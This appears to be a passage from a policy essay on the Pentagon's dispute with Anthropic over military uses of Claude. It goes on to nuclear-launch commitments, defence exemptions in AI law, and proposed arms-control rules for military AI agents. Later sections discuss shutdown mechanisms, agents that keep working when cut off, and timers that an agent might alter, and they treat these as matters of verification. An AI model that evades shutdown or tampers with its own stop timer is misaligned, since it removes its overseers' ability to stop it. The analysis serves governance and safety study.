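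Michael said in September that the military had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" without affecting operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Both men had reason to make the change sound easy. According to Scientific American, each model fails differently, so operators who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would have to learn to spot those of its replacement.

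Civilians led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and serving officers mostly carried out their decision. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps technology project, told Janes in March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven because the department had said so (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Retired senior officers and former civilian heads of the services filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but serving officers may have thought differently.

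### The case for the Pentagon

Hegseth's central argument was that in a democracy voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, and nobody elected Anthropic. Feaver thinks even the Joint Chiefs should defer to elected leaders. If generals have no veto over military policy, it would be strange to give one to a software supplier.

A company that refuses to help with autonomous weapons this year could refuse to help defend Taiwan next year because it sells products in China. If the armed forces relied on that company, its commercial interests could affect whether the United States kept its promises to an ally. This argument does not depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

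Exceptions are also hard to apply in a war. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that both of Anthropic's exceptions had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a supplier. Suppose Claude sorted radar tracks for a ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles. The sorting might count as part of an autonomous weapon or as routine analysis, and the crew would have no time to ask. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the proposal had a serious defect, although Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions.

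The Pentagon also worried about what a supplier might train into later versions of its model. Katsas's majority referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). An army can test each new version, but testers may not think of the situation in which it refuses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that makes itself essential and then reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026).

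### The case for Anthropic

In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's restrictions came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave" and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. An aircraft maker can similarly refuse to certify a plane for a heavier load without claiming authority over military operations. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to choose human targets, a task in which a mistake could kill the wrong people.

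Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was only partly technical. It argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, and also that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A government can lawfully obtain many separate facts about a person, such as where they shop and whom they write to. Before AI, few agencies had the staff to assemble these facts for millions of people, so there was little need for a law against it. The second argument is a judgement about what the law should be, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

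The company also denied that it was seeking a veto. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them or monitoring how the military used Claude. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the case was not about "forcing the Department of War to do business with Anthropic".

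The Pentagon's democratic argument is a good reason not to let suppliers set national policy, and enough reason to buy from another supplier. It is a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat. Facing that choice could discourage suppliers from reporting that a model is unsafe for some task, which commanders need to know.

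"Any lawful use" also restrains the military less than it seems to. No treaty or federal statute requires a person to approve each attack, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy the Pentagon can change. The phrase therefore mostly leaves decisions about autonomous weapons to the executive branch. If Hegseth's concern was that elected officials should decide, a law from Congress would address it better than a contract term and would bind every supplier equally.

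In an October brief quoted by Vincent, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, said that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have the ability to conduct mass domestic surveillance, "much less how it could exercise it lawfully". The Pentagon could answer that it objected to the principle of a supplier's veto and had no plans for either use, but in that case the exceptions would have constrained it little.

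### What other suppliers accepted

*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February. By OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction forbids only what the rules already forbid, although it sounds close to Anthropic's exception. The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at the time of the agreement, so its systems would still have to meet those standards if the Pentagon later relaxed them.

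Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a message to his staff. But OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the work his company was losing, and technical safeguards may do some good even where the contract's wording is loose. OpenAI said it would keep running its own safety systems on the models, which would give it some practical influence over them. According to the evidence in Lin's court, Anthropic had no such influence over models it had already delivered.

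Less is public about the other contracts. xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini are also available to the military. Since Hegseth's memorandum applied to every AI contract, both companies have presumably accepted "any lawful use". Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Michael concluded from the dispute that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers makes the military less exposed to a sudden failure, but no single company's refusal will then restrain it for long.

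### Promises about nuclear launch

Some states have already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a commitment about AI that does not depend on any supplier. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing those decisions. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has joined neither statement, and neither is legally binding.

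The difference in wording affects which jobs software could take over. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and told his superiors. He could not launch anything, but he helped determine what Soviet leaders would believe. The 2022 statement covers a job like his, because he was informing a decision. The Biden–Xi understanding, read literally, would allow software to replace him as long as a person made the final choice.

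Some in the military have endorsed the narrower limit. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. His position resembles the chiefs' position on other treaties, because he ruled out a use that no American commander seemed to want and kept the uses his command was developing.

### Laws that leave out defence

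Most general AI laws exempt military use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, national security is a matter for member states, and international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. But if a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the act covers the system, except for its military use. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market must also meet the act's duties for such models, so some testing for civilian customers may benefit soldiers.

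The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, explicitly excludes matters of national defence. The organization had little choice, because its 1949 founding statute contains the same exclusion. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. In "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026), Reuters reported that six firms had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might examine a model that the Pentagon also buys, but these commitments apply to companies and do not limit what the armed forces may do with a model once they have it.

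These exemptions have a reasonable basis, since a civilian regulator is badly placed to judge a targeting system. But the diplomats at the CCW, who might judge military systems instead, are discussing only weapons. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks through other software without a person directing each step, might manage an army's fuel supplies or search an enemy's computer network. An agent used this way falls outside both sets of rules because it is neither a civilian product nor a weapon that selects targets.

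### The four criteria of 1963 applied to AI

The Joint Chiefs' tests for the Limited Test Ban Treaty offer a way to judge how a military might respond to rules that fill this gap. The table applies those tests to two possible commitments between the United States and its main rivals. The first limits the use of force by requiring that no AI system may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The second concerns control over the AI system and requires each state to have a tested way to shut down every military AI agent it deploys. The judgements are illustrative, and a real review would use secret information.

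| Criterion | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | A tested shutdown for every deployed military agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals gain no important advantage that the United States could not overcome | Met. Automatic launch saves only minutes, and submarines can retaliate later | Doubtful. A rival that keeps the rule loosely could have agents that go on working when jamming cuts them off |
| Successful cheating would not seriously affect the military balance | Probably met. A secret automatic launcher deters nobody | Doubtful. Cheating would be easy to hide and might pay off in cyber operations |
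| The United States could leave without undue delay | Met | Met |
| Gains elsewhere make up for any failure on advantage or cheating | Hardly needed, though the risk of accidental war would fall | Needed. Each side could trust the other to stop its agents in a crisis |

The launch commitment easily meets the criteria, which helps explain why governments have already made versions of it. The shutdown commitment depends on the last criterion, as the test ban did. Suppose two countries agree to a ceasefire in a cyber conflict. If one can't stop its agents, it will break the ceasefire unintentionally, and the other will probably assume bad faith. Both countries would therefore benefit from a reliable way to shut agents down.

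The chiefs designed the criteria to compare one side's gains with the other's, but a mistaken launch or a runaway agent could harm both. A state that secretly skipped its shutdown tests would expose its own networks first, which gives it a reason to comply that it would not have had when considering a secret nuclear test. A reviewer who looked only at relative advantage would miss that reason.

The main military objection to a shutdown is that an enemy might use it. One design stops an agent automatically unless headquarters renews its permission at fixed intervals. If the interval is ten minutes, a faulty agent can run for at most ten minutes after headquarters withholds permission, but an enemy can stop every agent by jamming the signal for just over ten minutes. A six-hour interval would force the enemy to jam the signal for six hours, but a faulty agent could do damage for just as long.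 The right interval would vary with the task, as Colonel Bell's limits of time and place do for weapons. The timer would also have to be kept where the agent couldn't alter it.

### Where verification fails

Seismographs can detect a nuclear test from another country, and inspectors can count missile launchers, but neither method reveals who or what makes a launch decision. An inspector in a command post might see an officer at a desk, but could not know whether software would bypass that officer in a war. Letting foreign inspectors examine the system would expose its weaknesses, and engineers could change it afterward.

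A state could also comply in name only. If a president has a few minutes to respond to a warning and a program recommends launch, a person still makes the decision, but may only be able to trust the program or not, much like an air defence crew with four seconds. No inspection would detect this, because the equipment would be exactly as the state had declared it.

Shutdown is easier to demonstrate, because observers could watch a drill. But a drill tests one agent under one set of conditions. If an agent stops in each of 100 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. To establish a failure rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They would have to start again with each new version of the model, and even a perfect record would be little evidence of how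 the agent would behave in situations they never tried.

Observers would also need to know that the model in the drill was the one in service. A government could give them a digital fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file, to compare with the fingerprint of a model on a military server. This check would cover only the servers the government showed them, and it would not reveal undeclared copies elsewhere or changes in the software connected to the model. The 1963 treaty could survive weak monitoring of some environments because the chiefs thought cheating there would bring little advantage. Governments would need similar confidence that secret AI agents would bring little advantage, and nobody yet has a good basis for it.

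### What a military might ask for in return

For the launch commitment, the chiefs would probably ask to keep using AI to detect attacks and plan responses. They might also want better warning sensors and communications that would survive a first strike. Funding these improvements would support the commitment, because a president who can wait has less need for advice from AI. Unrestricted use of AI in warning would weaken the commitment, because the software could then influence the launch decision without formally making it.

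The armed forces would certainly insist on controlling any shutdown switch themselves. The Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic came largely from a fear that someone else might control it, and Trump's June memorandum already tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system they depend on. A commitment that gave each country's own chain of command the power to shut systems down would satisfy this demand. Soldiers would still rely on the supplier to explain why an agent had misbehaved and to train a better one.

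The chiefs would probably also demand a replacement for whatever the military turns off. Officers who plan all their strikes with one agent will hesitate to stop it in the middle of a battle, even if it is behaving strangely. The chiefs could ask for a second supplier, spare systems, and regular exercises in which staff do the work by hand. Unlike most of the 1963 safeguards, these would make officers more willing to apply the limit they had accepted.

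Exemptions would need scrutiny. Navies would want one for defences against incoming missiles, which seems reasonable if the crew can still switch the system off between attacks. A request to exempt systems until they are formally deployed would be more worrying. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons apparently went unused for ten years, probably partly because systems were classed as experimental. An experimental agent on a live military network can do as much harm as a deployed one, and its operators will have had less practice in stopping it.
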